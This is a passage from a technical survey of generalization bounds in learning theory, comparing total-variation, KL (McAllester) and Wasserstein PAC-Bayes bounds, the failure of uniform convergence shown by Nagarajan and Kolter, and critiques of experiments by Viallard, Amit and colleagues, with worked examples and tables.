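where c is a universal constant. Amit and colleagues know of no published value for c, though bounds with explicit constants exist at the price of an extra logarithm of n. One textbook version gives u of about 0.14 for linear classifiers with nine inputs, whose VC dimension is 10, when n = 10,000. Beck and colleagues recover the VC bound from their transport framework and add a version based on Rademacher complexity, another measure of how rich a class is.

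The TV bound covers the linear classifiers and thresholds for which Livni and Moran proved that the KL term can be arbitrarily large, because TV never exceeds 1. For thresholds, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the difference between the fraction of examples below any point and the true probability of falling below it. It gives u = 0.030 for n = 10,000, regardless of the number of possible inputs. The TV bound is then at most 0.039 for every posterior, including a Dirac distribution on one threshold.

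However, the guarantee comes from VC theory. With many possible inputs, a posterior that concentrates near the true threshold has a TV near 1, and the plain uniform bound of 0.030 is smaller than 0.039.

### Narrow distributions that have separated

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* describes TV as the smallest probability that a draw from Q differs from a draw from P, over all ways of pairing the draws. Two weights that differ only in the ninth decimal place therefore count as much as two that are far apart. On a set of diameter R, W1 is at most R·TV, so a small TV implies a small Wasserstein distance, but TV can be large even when the Wasserstein distance is small.

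For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance s apart, TV is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within s/(2σ) of zero. In the table, s = 1, so W1 is 1 in every row, and u is still 0.10.

| Width σ | KL(Q‖P) | TV(Q, P) | McAllester's bound | TV bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
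| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.103 |

The TV bound is never the smallest in this family. McAllester's bound is smaller while the distributions overlap, and the uniform bound of 0.10 is smaller once they separate. The TV bound is also never the smallest when Q is the prior restricted to a set of probability p. At p = 1/2, TV is 0.5, half its maximum, while the KL divergence is only 0.69. McAllester's bound stays below 0.10 until p falls to about e^(−188).

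This gets worse with more weights. Shrinking the standard deviations of a million independent Gaussian weights by 1% gives a KL divergence of about 100, but TV is within a billionth of 1, because the length of a sampled weight vector almost always shows which distribution it came from. The TV bound is then also nearly flat, so gradient descent on it could not bring a distant posterior back towards the prior.

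The TV bound helps when most of the posterior matches the prior and a small part lies where the prior has little mass. If a tenth of the posterior's mass lies outside the prior's support, the KL divergence is infinite, while the TV bound is 0.041. But such a predictor still samples from the untrained prior nine times out of ten, which is rarely desirable.

Unlike the KL divergence, TV can be estimated from draws with guaranteed accuracy when both densities are known. It is the average under P of the positive part of 1 − dQ/dP, which always lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality 10,000 draws determine it to within 0.014 with 95% confidence.

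### Uniform convergence for large networks

With 10,000 examples, the explicit VC bound above reaches 1 at a VC dimension of about 1,800, and networks with a million weights have far larger VC dimensions. With u = 1, the TV bound is below 0.1 only if the TV distance is below 0.0094, so the posterior must share more than 99% of its mass with the prior. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that uniform bounds are extremely loose for large models.

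Researchers have tried to find better values of u by measuring the size of the weights instead of counting them. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST one image at a time. As n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the distance between the starting and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the bounds grew as n^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

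They then proved that even the best possible uniform bound can fail. This bound covers only the hypotheses the algorithm outputs on typical training sets, the smallest class one could use. In their simplest example, each input has a few informative coordinates and D coordinates of Gaussian noise, with D much larger than n. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which sums the training inputs multiplied by their labels.

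The informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score of the correct class on every input. On a training input, the weights also contain that input's own noise, which adds about 32 more. On a new input, the noise adds or subtracts only about 32·√(n/D), so the test error is tiny when D is large enough.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a set that is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the classifier trained on the original set gives the correct class a score of about 4 − 32 = −28 on each reversed input, so it misclassifies all of them. Any collection of training sets with high probability contains both a set and its reversed version. A uniform bound must therefore allow for a classifier with a true error ε near 0 and an error of 1 on the sample, so u is at least 1 − ε.

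A similar construction worked for a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified the entire new set, although its test error fell as n^(−0.5).

The theorem also extends to KL-based PAC-Bayes bounds that other researchers had converted into guarantees for deterministic networks. In the linear example, whatever the prior, one kind of conversion cannot give a bound below about 0.22, and another cannot give one much below 1. The theorem doesn't cover bounds for the noisy predictors themselves.

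The theorem rules out the usual ways of obtaining u, but it does not rule out a useful TV bound. In the reversed set, the sample error exceeds the true error, so the gap is negative. The TV proof also works with the positive part of the gap, and then needs only an upper limit on the gap. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result does not apply to such one-sided bounds, but that they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided.

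### Replies to the failure of uniform convergence

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the two-sphere result to the dataset and the architecture. They study infinitely wide ReLU networks, whose training reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. Moving a point from one sphere to the other multiplies the network's output by the ratio of the radii and adds a term proportional to the variance of the output bias. Rescaling cannot change the sign of the output, so only the added term can change the predicted class. If that term is too small, the network gives a moved training point its old label, which is now wrong. A larger output bias or enough training examples remove this error.

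This explains the spheres but not the linear example, where the noise coordinates cause the failure. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) found a related problem for margin bounds, which bound the error using the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. In a linear problem with many more dimensions than examples, any such bound of polynomial form exceeds a fixed constant on nearly half of all training sets, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin.

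Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*) accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor in such examples, and apply it to a substitute predictor instead. They split the learned predictor's expected gap into three parts: the difference in risk between the two predictors, the substitute's gap, and the difference in training error. A predictor that fits its training data perfectly can be paired with a substitute that makes some training errors but has a much smaller gap. In linear regression with more weights than examples, for instance, the substitute comes from applying the same fitting method to noiseless labels. Uniform convergence bounds the substitute's gap, and bounding the other two parts separately then gives a bound on the original predictor's expected risk.

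### Dropping the assumption

Amit and colleagues left open whether high-probability IPM bounds are possible without uniform convergence. Suppose again that H contains a network that has memorised the examples and fails on everything else. A posterior that uses this network with probability t and otherwise follows the prior has a TV of at most t from the prior and a gap of about t. Without uniform convergence or another assumption in its place, a TV bound therefore cannot be much smaller than TV itself. The split bound with u = 1 already comes close to this limit, since it is at most TV + 0.026 in the running example.

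Amit and colleagues suggest restricting uniform convergence to hypotheses with low training loss, but that would not exclude the memorising network, whose training loss is zero. The 2026 TV bounds of Beck and colleagues still rely on uniform convergence.

*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) bounds the largest generalization gap over only the hypotheses in a random set produced by training, such as all the weights that a training run passes through. The bound is of order √((I + C)/n), where C measures the complexity of the set and I measures how far the distribution over sets has moved from a prior over sets. C can be much smaller than the complexity of all of H, but I is a KL-type term, so it again restricts where the posterior, now a distribution over sets, can put mass.

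Another way to limit the gap is to assume that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes only gradually with the weights. The Wasserstein bounds of Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues use this assumption in place of uniform convergence.

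## Wasserstein bounds that need only a Lipschitz loss

A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss on any one example by at most L·r. (L(h) still denotes the risk of h.) The 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, but smoother substitutes often are. With a Lipschitz loss, a posterior close to the prior in Wasserstein distance must have a generalisation gap similar to the prior's.

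### Two definitions of W1

A coupling of Q and P is a joint distribution over pairs (h, h′) in which h on its own has distribution Q and h′ on its own has distribution P. It works like a plan for moving the mass of P onto Q, and its cost is the average distance between h and h′. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1(Q, P) = the smallest value of E[‖h − h′‖] over all couplings of Q and P.

Suppose P puts half its mass on 0 and half on 10, while Q puts half on 1 and half on 11. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 10 to 11 gives an average distance of 1. Drawing h and h′ independently is also a coupling, but its average distance is 5.5.

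By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, W1 is the largest difference between the averages of a 1-Lipschitz function under Q and P. Here the function f(h) = h averages 6 under Q and 5 under P, so W1 is at least 1. In general, every coupling gives an upper bound on W1, and every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound.

W2 uses the square root of the average squared distance instead. It is never smaller than W1, so any bound in terms of W1 also holds with W2.

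### The basic inequality

Let Lip(Δ) be the Lipschitz constant of the gap. For any coupling of Q and P,

Δ(Q) − Δ(P) = E[Δ(h) − Δ(h′)] ≤ Lip(Δ)·E[‖h − h′‖].

Choosing the cheapest coupling gives

Δ(Q) ≤ Δ(P) + Lip(Δ)·W1(Q, P).

This is the change of measure for the whole Wasserstein family, and it needs no exponential moment and no absolute continuity.

Both terms on the right are easy to bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality again limits the prior's own gap Δ(P) to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The risk and the training loss are both averages of L-Lipschitz functions, so each is L-Lipschitz and their difference has a constant of at most 2L. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior therefore satisfies

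Δ(Q) ≤ 2L·W1(Q, P) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The table compares this bound with McAllester's for two Gaussians of equal width whose means are 1 apart, with L = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Width σ | McAllester, n = 10,000 | Wasserstein, n = 10,000 | McAllester, n = 1,000,000 | Wasserstein, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0.201 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.212 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.212 | 0.50 | 0.201 |

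The Wasserstein bound does not depend on the width σ, but it hardly improves with more data, because only the confidence term falls with n and 2L·W1 stays at 0.2. When the confidence terms are small, McAllester's bound for a shift s is about s/(2σ√n) and the Wasserstein bound is about 2Ls. The Wasserstein bound is therefore smaller when σ is below 1/(4L√n), whatever the shift. This threshold is 0.025 for 10,000 examples and 0.0025 for a million.

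The Lipschitz assumption alone cannot make the 2L·W1 term shrink as n grows. Suppose H has a separate direction for every possible training set S. Moving a distance t in that direction lowers the loss on the examples in S by Lt/√2 and raises the loss on all other examples by the same amount. This loss is L-Lipschitz because points in different directions are far enough apart. If new examples almost never belong to S, moving a distance 1 in the direction of the actual training set gives a generalization gap of √2·L, or 0.14 here, however large n is.

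### Why this bound cannot show that training helped

The bound on the risk is the training loss plus the bound on the gap. Moving from P to Q lowers the training loss by at most L·W1(Q, P), because the training loss is L-Lipschitz, but it raises the bound on the gap by 2L·W1(Q, P). The risk bound for Q is therefore at least L·W1(Q, P) higher than the one for the prior P, so a learner who minimised it would stay at the prior. In the example, a shift of 1 lowers the training loss by at most 0.1 and adds 0.2 to the bound on the gap.

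McAllester's bound doesn't have this problem. At width 0.1 and n = 10,000, it rises from 0.025 at the prior to 0.056 after a shift of 1, a rise smaller than the 0.1 that training could gain. At widths where the Wasserstein bound is smaller, McAllester's bound has already risen by more than training can gain, so neither bound can show an improvement for these Gaussians.

Training can lower a Wasserstein bound only if Lip(Δ) is smaller than L, meaning the gap varies less across hypotheses than the loss does. Otherwise the bound is useful mainly for showing that predictors close to a prior with low held-out loss are nearly as good as the prior.

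### Gaussians with many weights

For Gaussians over d independent weights with means μ_P and μ_Q and widths σ_P and σ_Q,

W2(Q, P)² = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² + d(σ_P − σ_Q)².

The best coupling shifts the centre of P to that of Q and rescales the noise by σ_Q/σ_P. If the means agree, W2 is √d·|σ_P − σ_Q|. W1 is almost the same when d is large, because the averages of the 1-Lipschitz function ‖h‖ under Q and P differ by nearly √d·|σ_P − σ_Q|, and by duality W1 is at least this difference.

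Narrowing a million weights from width 0.1 to 0.01 moves the distribution a Wasserstein distance of 90, even if its centre stays put. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.1, the Wasserstein bound on the generalisation gap is 18 at every sample size. The KL bound falls from 9.5 with 10,000 examples to 0.095 with 100 million.

Narrowing the distributions from 0.001 to 0.0001 leaves the KL divergence unchanged, because it depends on the ratio of their widths. The Wasserstein distance depends on the difference between the widths, so it falls to 0.9, and the limit on the gap becomes 0.19. Using no noise at all is better still. The prior and posterior are then Dirac distributions, and W1 is the distance between their weights, so the bound covers an ordinary deterministic network with its starting weights as the prior.

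In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, the distance between the starting and trained weights grew with the number of training examples. So if the loss's Lipschitz constant L stays the same, a Wasserstein bound with the starting weights as prior gets worse with more data.

### How large L is for a deep network

For linear classifiers, the Lipschitz constant L is easy to find. Viallard and colleagues use a margin loss that averages max(0, 1 − η·m) over the wrong labels, where m is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score, and η sets how steeply the loss changes with m. They show that L = √2·η for this loss when inputs have length at most 1.

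Even a one-unit neural network has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights if they are unbounded. The network f(x) = v·relu(w·x) with w = 1,000 and v = 0 outputs 0 at x = 1, and raising v by only 0.001 changes the output to 1. As w grows, the same change in v produces an arbitrarily large change in the output. Clipping the loss to stay between 0 and 1 doesn't help. Gaussian posteriors put some mass on arbitrarily large weights, so they don't satisfy the Lipschitz assumption unless the learner truncates them.

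If the learner limits the size of the weights, L is finite, as Viallard and colleagues prove by induction over the layers. They don't compute a value for L, and the constant in their proof is a product with one factor per layer. For example, if each weight matrix in a ten-layer network can stretch a vector threefold, a change of size 1 in the first layer can move the output by 3⁹, or about 20,000. If L were that large, then with 10,000 examples the weights could move by only about two millionths in total before the bound passed 0.1. Actual networks are usually much less sensitive than this, but the theorem needs a constant that holds for every pair of hypotheses in H.

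### Earlier bounds on the average gap

Before 2022, Wasserstein bounds mostly concerned the gap averaged over all training sets. Wang, Diaz and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic View of Generalization via Wasserstein Distance* (2019), compare the posterior Q_S, which the algorithm produces from the training set S, with P̄, the average of these posteriors over all training sets. If the training loss is L-Lipschitz for every S, then

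|E[Δ(Q_S)]| ≤ L·E[W1(Q_S, P̄)].

The proof uses the fact that, on average, the loss of trained weights on fresh examples equals the loss on S of weights trained on another training set. Those other weights have distribution P̄, so the average gap is the average of L̂(P̄) − L̂(Q_S), and duality bounds this difference for each S. The constant is L instead of 2L because the difference doesn't include the risk.

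Unlike bounds based on KL-type quantities, this one can be finite for a deterministic algorithm. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has one weight w and whose training loss is the difference between |w| and |z̄|, where z̄ is the mean of n Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. Gradient descent from a random start within ε of zero ends close to z̄ or −z̄, and the bound is

6.25ε + 3σ√(2/(πn)).

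With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and negligible ε, this is 0.024. L stays at 1, but the bound falls with n because training on any large training set gives nearly the same weights.

W1(Q_S, P̄) can still be much larger than the gap, since it measures how much the weights depend on all the examples together. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues, in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance* (2021), instead measure the influence of one example at a time. Let Q_i be the distribution of the trained weights when example i is known and the others are still random. Then

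|E[Δ(Q_S)]| ≤ (L/n)·Σ_i E[W1(Q_i, P̄)],

and the right-hand side is never larger than that of Wang and colleagues.

They test it on estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian from n samples, with the sample mean as the estimate and the Euclidean distance as the loss. For d = 250, n = 100 and unit variance, their exact formula gives a gap of 0.158. The bound of Wang and colleagues is about 2.2, and the one-example bound is about 0.158. As n grows, the gap and the one-example bound both fall as 1/n, while the bound of Wang and colleagues falls only as 1/√n.

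Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also connect these bounds to the KL divergence. If any two distinct hypotheses are a distance 1 apart, W1 becomes total variation, and any loss between 0 and 1 is 1-Lipschitz, so no separate Lipschitz assumption is needed. The one-example bound is then never worse than the KL-type bound √(I/(2n)), where I is the average KL divergence of Q_S from P̄.

Neither result gives a certificate for a trained network. The distribution P̄ depends on the unknown source, so the learner cannot compute the distances. A small average gap also does not rule out rare failures, since an average of 0.01 is compatible with a gap of 1 on one training set in a hundred.

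### High probability, heavy tails and several priors

Viallard and colleagues proved Wasserstein bounds that hold with high probability and allow priors trained on part of the data. The learner splits the n examples into K blocks S_1, …, S_K and chooses K priors. Prior P_i may depend on every block except S_i. For blocks of equal size, a non-negative L-Lipschitz loss and priors under which the average squared loss is at most 1, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

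Δ(Q) ≤ 2L·(average of W1(Q, P_i) over the K priors) + √( 2K·ln(K/δ) / n ).

The proof applies the basic inequality to each block separately and adds up the results. The new part is the bound on each prior's own gap, which allows heavy-tailed losses, meaning losses that are occasionally enormous, as can happen when predicting incomes or insurance claims. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover such losses.

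A non-negative loss can be far above its mean on some examples, but it cannot be far below. Only the second kind of deviation matters here, because it makes the training loss look too good. For any x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Setting x = λℓ, where ℓ is the loss of a fixed hypothesis on a random example and λ is a positive number, and averaging gives

E[exp( λ(E[ℓ] − ℓ) − λ²E[ℓ²]/2 )] ≤ 1.

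Because the examples are independent, the same limit holds for the sum over a block. Averaging over the prior and applying Markov's and Jensen's inequalities, as in McAllester's proof, limits the prior's gap on a block of b examples to ln(K/δ)/(λb) + λ/2. The best λ makes this √(2 ln(K/δ)/b). Viallard and colleagues use Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's for sequences, but Markov's is enough when the block size is fixed. For losses between 0 and 1, a separate argument halves the last term of the theorem.

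The condition on the squared loss applies only to the priors, whereas earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for heavy tails needed it for every posterior. The priors are enough here because moving from a prior to the posterior changes the loss on any example, even an extreme one, by at most L times the distance moved. A second theorem drops the requirement that the loss be non-negative but adds terms for the variance of the loss under the priors.

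### How many priors

When K = 1, the single prior is chosen without using any data. A larger K lets each prior train on more of the data, which can bring it closer to the posterior, but leaves fewer examples for checking each prior. The table gives the last term of the bound for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Priors K | Examples each prior may use | Last term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.024 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.038 |
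| 20 | 95% | 0.155 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.390 |
| 10,000 | all but one | 4.94 |

Viallard and colleagues suggest K = √n, which is 100 here, as a compromise, but use K = 0.2√n, or 20, in their experiments. They say there is no theoretical intuition for the second value. The last term would be much smaller with only a handful of priors, so a larger K tightens the bound only if it reduces the distances by more than it increases the last term.

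To show that the distances can vanish, they consider a Gibbs posterior, with density proportional to exp(−λL̂(h)), on a bounded set of hypotheses. For fixed λ and K, leaving out a block changes L̂ less and less as n grows, so W1(Q, P_i) goes to zero, though the argument gives no rate. The KL bound does better here. With a loss between 0 and 1, the density of Q relative to a uniform prior is at most e^λ, so the KL divergence is at most λ and McAllester's bound falls as √(λ/(2n)), even though the prior is untrained.

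A simpler bound on the risk of Q is the average loss of the K priors P_i, each measured on its own held-out block, plus L times the average W1 distance from Q to the priors, plus the theorem's last term. This is cross-validation followed by a transfer to Q. It is never worse than the theorem's bound, because the loss of P_i on its block is at most the loss of Q there plus L·W1(Q, P_i). So the objection that using a trained prior amounts to using a test set also applies to these bounds, and including the training loss of Q does not tighten the guarantee.

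### From the theorem to a training objective

Viallard and colleagues turn the theorem into a method for training deterministic networks, with Dirac distributions as the posterior and all the priors. It has two stages:

1. Train K networks with weights w_1, …, w_K by minimising the training loss, each skipping its own block of the data.
2. Train the final network on all the data by minimising L̂(w) + ε·(average of ‖w − w_i‖ over the K networks).

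The penalty resembles weight decay, but it pulls the weights towards networks that have already learned the task instead of towards zero. The pull doesn't grow with distance, because the penalty uses the distance rather than its square.

The theorem sets the penalty weight ε to 2L, which equals 1 for the L = 1/2 used in the experiments. The experiments instead use ε = 1/n or 1/√n, which are about 0.00003 and 0.005 on half of MNIST (35,000 images). With a correct L and ε = 2L, the final network would have been one of the K trained networks, and its certificate could never have been better than their average held-out loss. The weaker penalties allow the network to move, but the training objective no longer bounds the risk. L = 1/2 is also an assumption. It requires η to be at most 0.35 for the linear models, and nobody computed L for the neural networks.

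Viallard and colleagues report training and test errors but no certificates. On MNIST a certificate would have been vacuous. With 37 priors, the bound's last term is 0.12 for the margin loss. This loss divides by the number of classes, so a misclassified image may have a loss of only a little over 1/10. Converting the bound into an error rate therefore multiplies it by 10, which takes the last term alone above 1.

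They also derive an online version, in which examples arrive one at a time and the learner updates the weights after each. The prior at each step is the previous predictor. The bound limits the average gap over the whole sequence by

(2L/n)·(total distance the weights travel) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

If step i has length 1/√i, the total distance after 10,000 steps is about 200, and with L = 1/2 the first term is 0.02. Here the bound falls with n, but it applies to the average of all the predictors along the way, not to the last one. The matching algorithm minimises the loss on the newest example plus the distance from the previous weights, and limits each step to length 1. The pseudocode in the appendix keeps the step limit but omits the distance term.

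### The experiments

Viallard and colleagues compared both methods with unpenalised training, using empirical risk minimisation as the baseline in the batch case and gradient descent in the online case. They tested linear classifiers and networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, FashionMNIST and 11 UCI classification datasets, using half of each dataset for training and half for testing. The table gives the number of datasets on which the new method had a lower, equal or higher test error, to three decimals.

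| Setting | Model | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | linear | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| All data at once | network | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Online | linear | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Online | network | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The paper reports 11 and 9 wins in the first two rows because it counts ties as wins. These two rows also use the better of the two penalty weights for each dataset, chosen by test error, which favours the new method. With ε = 1/√n throughout, the new method wins on 7 datasets and loses on 4 for each kind of model.

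The clearest gain was for the network on MNIST, where the test error fell from 12.7% to 9.4%. But the baseline network was underfitting, with a training error of 11.9%; networks of this kind usually reach a test error of about 2%. The penalty lowered the training error to 8.4%, but the gap between training and test error widened slightly, from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, whereas a method derived from a generalisation bound should narrow it.

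The trained priors contributed little to this gain. On MNIST, ordinary weight decay gave a test error of 9.5%, and a penalty on the distance from the random starting weights gave 9.6%. Across all 13 datasets with ε = 1/√n, trained priors gave a lower test error than weight decay on nine and a higher one on three. The largest difference was on Sensorless, where weight decay failed to learn and had an error of 91%, compared with 7.9% for trained priors and 7.8% for training with no penalty.

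Some of the differences look like noise, and the tables have no error bars. On the Segmentation dataset, the test error of the network with ε = 1/n ranged from 17.6% to 84.5% depending on K, with no clear trend, while the baseline's was 38.9%. The linear model on MNIST had an error of 21.6% with the weaker penalty but about 9% with either the stronger penalty or none, which suggests that the optimiser sometimes failed.

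In the online setting, the new method took ten gradient steps on each example, while the baseline, online gradient descent, took one. On MNIST, the network's average error was 26.5% with the new method and 52.1% with the baseline. Viallard and colleagues suggest that the baseline underfits because a single step may not lower the loss enough. Giving both methods ten steps would show how much of the improvement comes from limiting the distance.

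## Wasserstein bounds that shrink with the sample size

The term 2L·W1(Q, P) does not fall with n because it covers the worst case, in which the gap between the risk and the training loss changes as fast as is possible for a Lipschitz loss. Usually the gap changes much more slowly than the loss, since moving the weights tends to change the training loss and the risk by similar amounts. For the Wasserstein term to fall with n, this must hold for every pair of hypotheses at once.

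### The slope of the gap

Take two hypotheses h and h′ a distance ρ apart, both chosen before the data arrive. On any example their losses differ by at most Lρ in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ(h) − Δ(h′) ≤ Lρ·√( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

With L = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap changes by at most 0.0024 per unit of distance, about 1/80 of the worst case, 2L = 0.2.

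The learner cannot use this directly, because the coupling pairs hypotheses from the prior with hypotheses the learner chooses after seeing the examples. In the earlier example with a separate direction for every possible training set, almost every fixed pair has a small slope, but the slope in the direction of the actual training set is √2·L at every n.

So let s be a number such that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, |Δ(h) − Δ(h′)| ≤ s‖h − h′‖ for all pairs in H. The coupling argument, with Hoeffding's inequality for the prior's own gap, gives

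Δ(Q) ≤ s·W1(Q, P) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

We call this the slope bound. For a finite class of M hypotheses, dividing δ/2 among the M² ordered pairs gives s = L√(2 ln(2M²/δ)/n), which falls as 1/√n.

### The theorems of Amit and colleagues

Amit and colleagues get their Wasserstein bound from the IPM template, which works with the squared gap. If no gap exceeds u in size, then

|Δ(h)² − Δ(h′)²| = |Δ(h) − Δ(h′)|·|Δ(h) + Δ(h′)| ≤ 2us·‖h − h′‖.

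The template, with Lipschitz functions as its class, then gives

Δ(Q) ≤ √( 2us·W1(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n−1)) ).

Both u and s are of order 1/√n, so the coefficient of W1 is of order 1/n, like the coefficient of the KL divergence in McAllester's bound. For a finite class their theorem reads

Δ(Q) ≤ √( (8L ln(4M/δ)/n)·W1(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n−1)) ).

(The 8 could be a 4, because the proof doubles one factor without need.)

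Squaring the gap helps in the KL proof, but here it weakens the bound. The square-root bound improves on the uniform bound u only if s·W1 is below u/2, and in that range s·W1 is at most half of √(2us·W1). For M = 2^1000, n = 10,000 and L·W1 = 0.01, the uniform bound is 0.187, the theorem gives 0.079 and the slope bound gives 0.019. At L·W1 = 0.1, the theorem gives 0.238, worse than the uniform bound, while the slope bound gives 0.066.

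For infinite classes, Amit and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss converges uniformly, meaning that with high probability the average gradient over the training examples is within u_grad of the expected gradient at every hypothesis in a convex set H. The gap then has slope at most u_grad, and the coefficient of W1 becomes 2u·u_grad. Their proof applies the mean value theorem to each example separately, which evaluates the gradients at different hypotheses, but the assumption only covers gradients evaluated at the same hypothesis. Applying the theorem to the gap as a whole fixes this step.

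### Linear regression

Their worked case is linear regression. The inputs x have length at most r, the targets y lie between −1 and 1, the weights h have length at most 1/r, and the loss is (h·x − y)²/4, which never exceeds 1. Expanding the square shows that the gap depends on the data only through three averages over the training set, those of y², of the vector yx and of the matrix xxᵀ. If all three are close to their expected values, the gap and its gradient are small for every h at once. Amit and colleagues obtain u of order √(d/n) and u_grad of order r√(d/n), so the bound is of order

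√( r·W1(Q, P)·d/n ).

Two weight vectors are at most 2/r apart, so r·W1 is at most 2 and the bound is never much worse than uniform convergence.

The factor d can be avoided in this problem. An average of n independent vectors of length at most r typically lies within r/√n of its expected value in any number of dimensions. The same applies to the matrix xxᵀ, whose entries form a vector of length at most r², with r² in place of r. Beck and colleagues prove a bound for linear regression in which the coefficient of the transport distance falls as 1/n and does not contain d.

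### An experiment where the ranking reverses

Amit and colleagues computed their regression bound for d = 10. They drew inputs uniformly from a ball of radius 0.1 and set y to g·x plus noise, where g is a hidden vector of length at most 0.1 and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The prior was a Gaussian centred at zero and the posterior was a Gaussian of width 0.001, both projected onto the unit ball. In a third setup, the prior and posterior were Dirac distributions. Training adjusted only the posterior's mean. The table gives averages over ten runs at n = 400, where the test risk was 0.021 and the uniform bound on the risk was 3.32. The KL and W1 columns follow from the Gaussian formulas and the published bounds.

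| Prior width | Posterior width | KL(Q‖P) | W1(Q, P) | KL bound on the risk | Wasserstein bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 18 | 0.028 | 0.21 | 1.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 472 | 0.0028 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.0003 | none | 0.18 |

Amit and colleagues conclude that the Wasserstein bound generally improves on uniform convergence and may be tighter than the KL bound, depending on the prior and the posterior.

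There was almost nothing to learn in this task. The best possible risk is the noise floor of 1/48, or 0.0208, and g·x never exceeds 0.01, so a predictor that ignores the input comes within 0.00003 of that risk. The published bounds match a posterior whose mean stayed at zero, so the first two rows show only how each bound changes with width.

In the first row, the posterior is ten times narrower than the prior, as is usual after training, and the KL bound is much smaller than the Wasserstein bound. In the second row, the posterior is ten times wider than the prior, so the KL divergence is much larger and the KL bound rises. The Wasserstein bound falls because the difference between the widths is ten times smaller than in the first row.

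This is an advantage for the Wasserstein distance, but a learner has little reason to be in that situation, because the learner knows the prior's width and can give the posterior the same one. With both widths at 0.0001, the KL divergence is zero and the KL bound is 0.13. If the posterior must stay wide, mixing 1% of a Gaussian of width 0.001 into the prior beforehand caps the KL divergence at 4.6 and gives a bound of 0.15.

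The winning value of 0.39 is also vacuous. Inputs have norm at most 0.1 and weights have norm at most 1, so predictions are at most 0.1 in size and the loss is at most (1.1)²/4 = 0.30. Only the bounds of 0.21 and 0.18 in the table are below this maximum and therefore informative.

Much of the looseness comes from the constants. The published figures match a calculation with inputs of length up to 1, but the actual limit is 0.1. Using 0.1 lowers the uniform bound on the risk from 3.32 to 0.09, and the Wasserstein bound becomes 0.13 for both Gaussian priors. Uniform convergence then gives the best guarantee. Even with a limit of 1, the theorem of Beck and colleagues, rescaled to this loss, lowers the Wasserstein bound in the first row from 1.14 to about 0.14.

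No KL bound can match the result in the third row, which covers an ordinary deterministic predictor with a Dirac prior at zero. The value of 0.18 combines the training loss of 0.02, a confidence term that would be 0.11 on its own, and the effect of moving the weights by about 0.0003.

### Covering a ball of weights

Linear regression is special because three averages determine the whole gap. Haddouche and Guedj prove a bound for any L-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1 when H lies in a ball of radius R. They replace the infinite set of hypotheses by a finite one, as follows:

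1. Choose N centres so that every hypothesis is within ε = 1/n of one of them. In d dimensions, (1 + 2Rn)^d centres are enough.
2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to every pair of centres, dividing the failure probability among the N² pairs.
3. Extend the result to all hypotheses. Moving from a hypothesis to its nearest centre changes the gap by at most 2Lε.

The logarithm of N² is 2d ln(1 + 2Rn), so the slope between hypotheses that are not extremely close together is about

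s ≈ 2L·√( d ln(1 + 2Rn) / n ).

The argument does not bound the slope below the scale ε, so Haddouche and Guedj replace the distance ‖h − h′‖ with the cost ε + ‖h − h′‖. They then apply a form of duality that holds for any cost.

Like Amit and colleagues, they work with the squared gap. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

|Δ(Q)| ≤ √( 2L(2L+1)·(2d ln(3(1+2Rn)/δ)/n)·(W1(Q, P) + ε_n) + ln(3n/δ)/n ),

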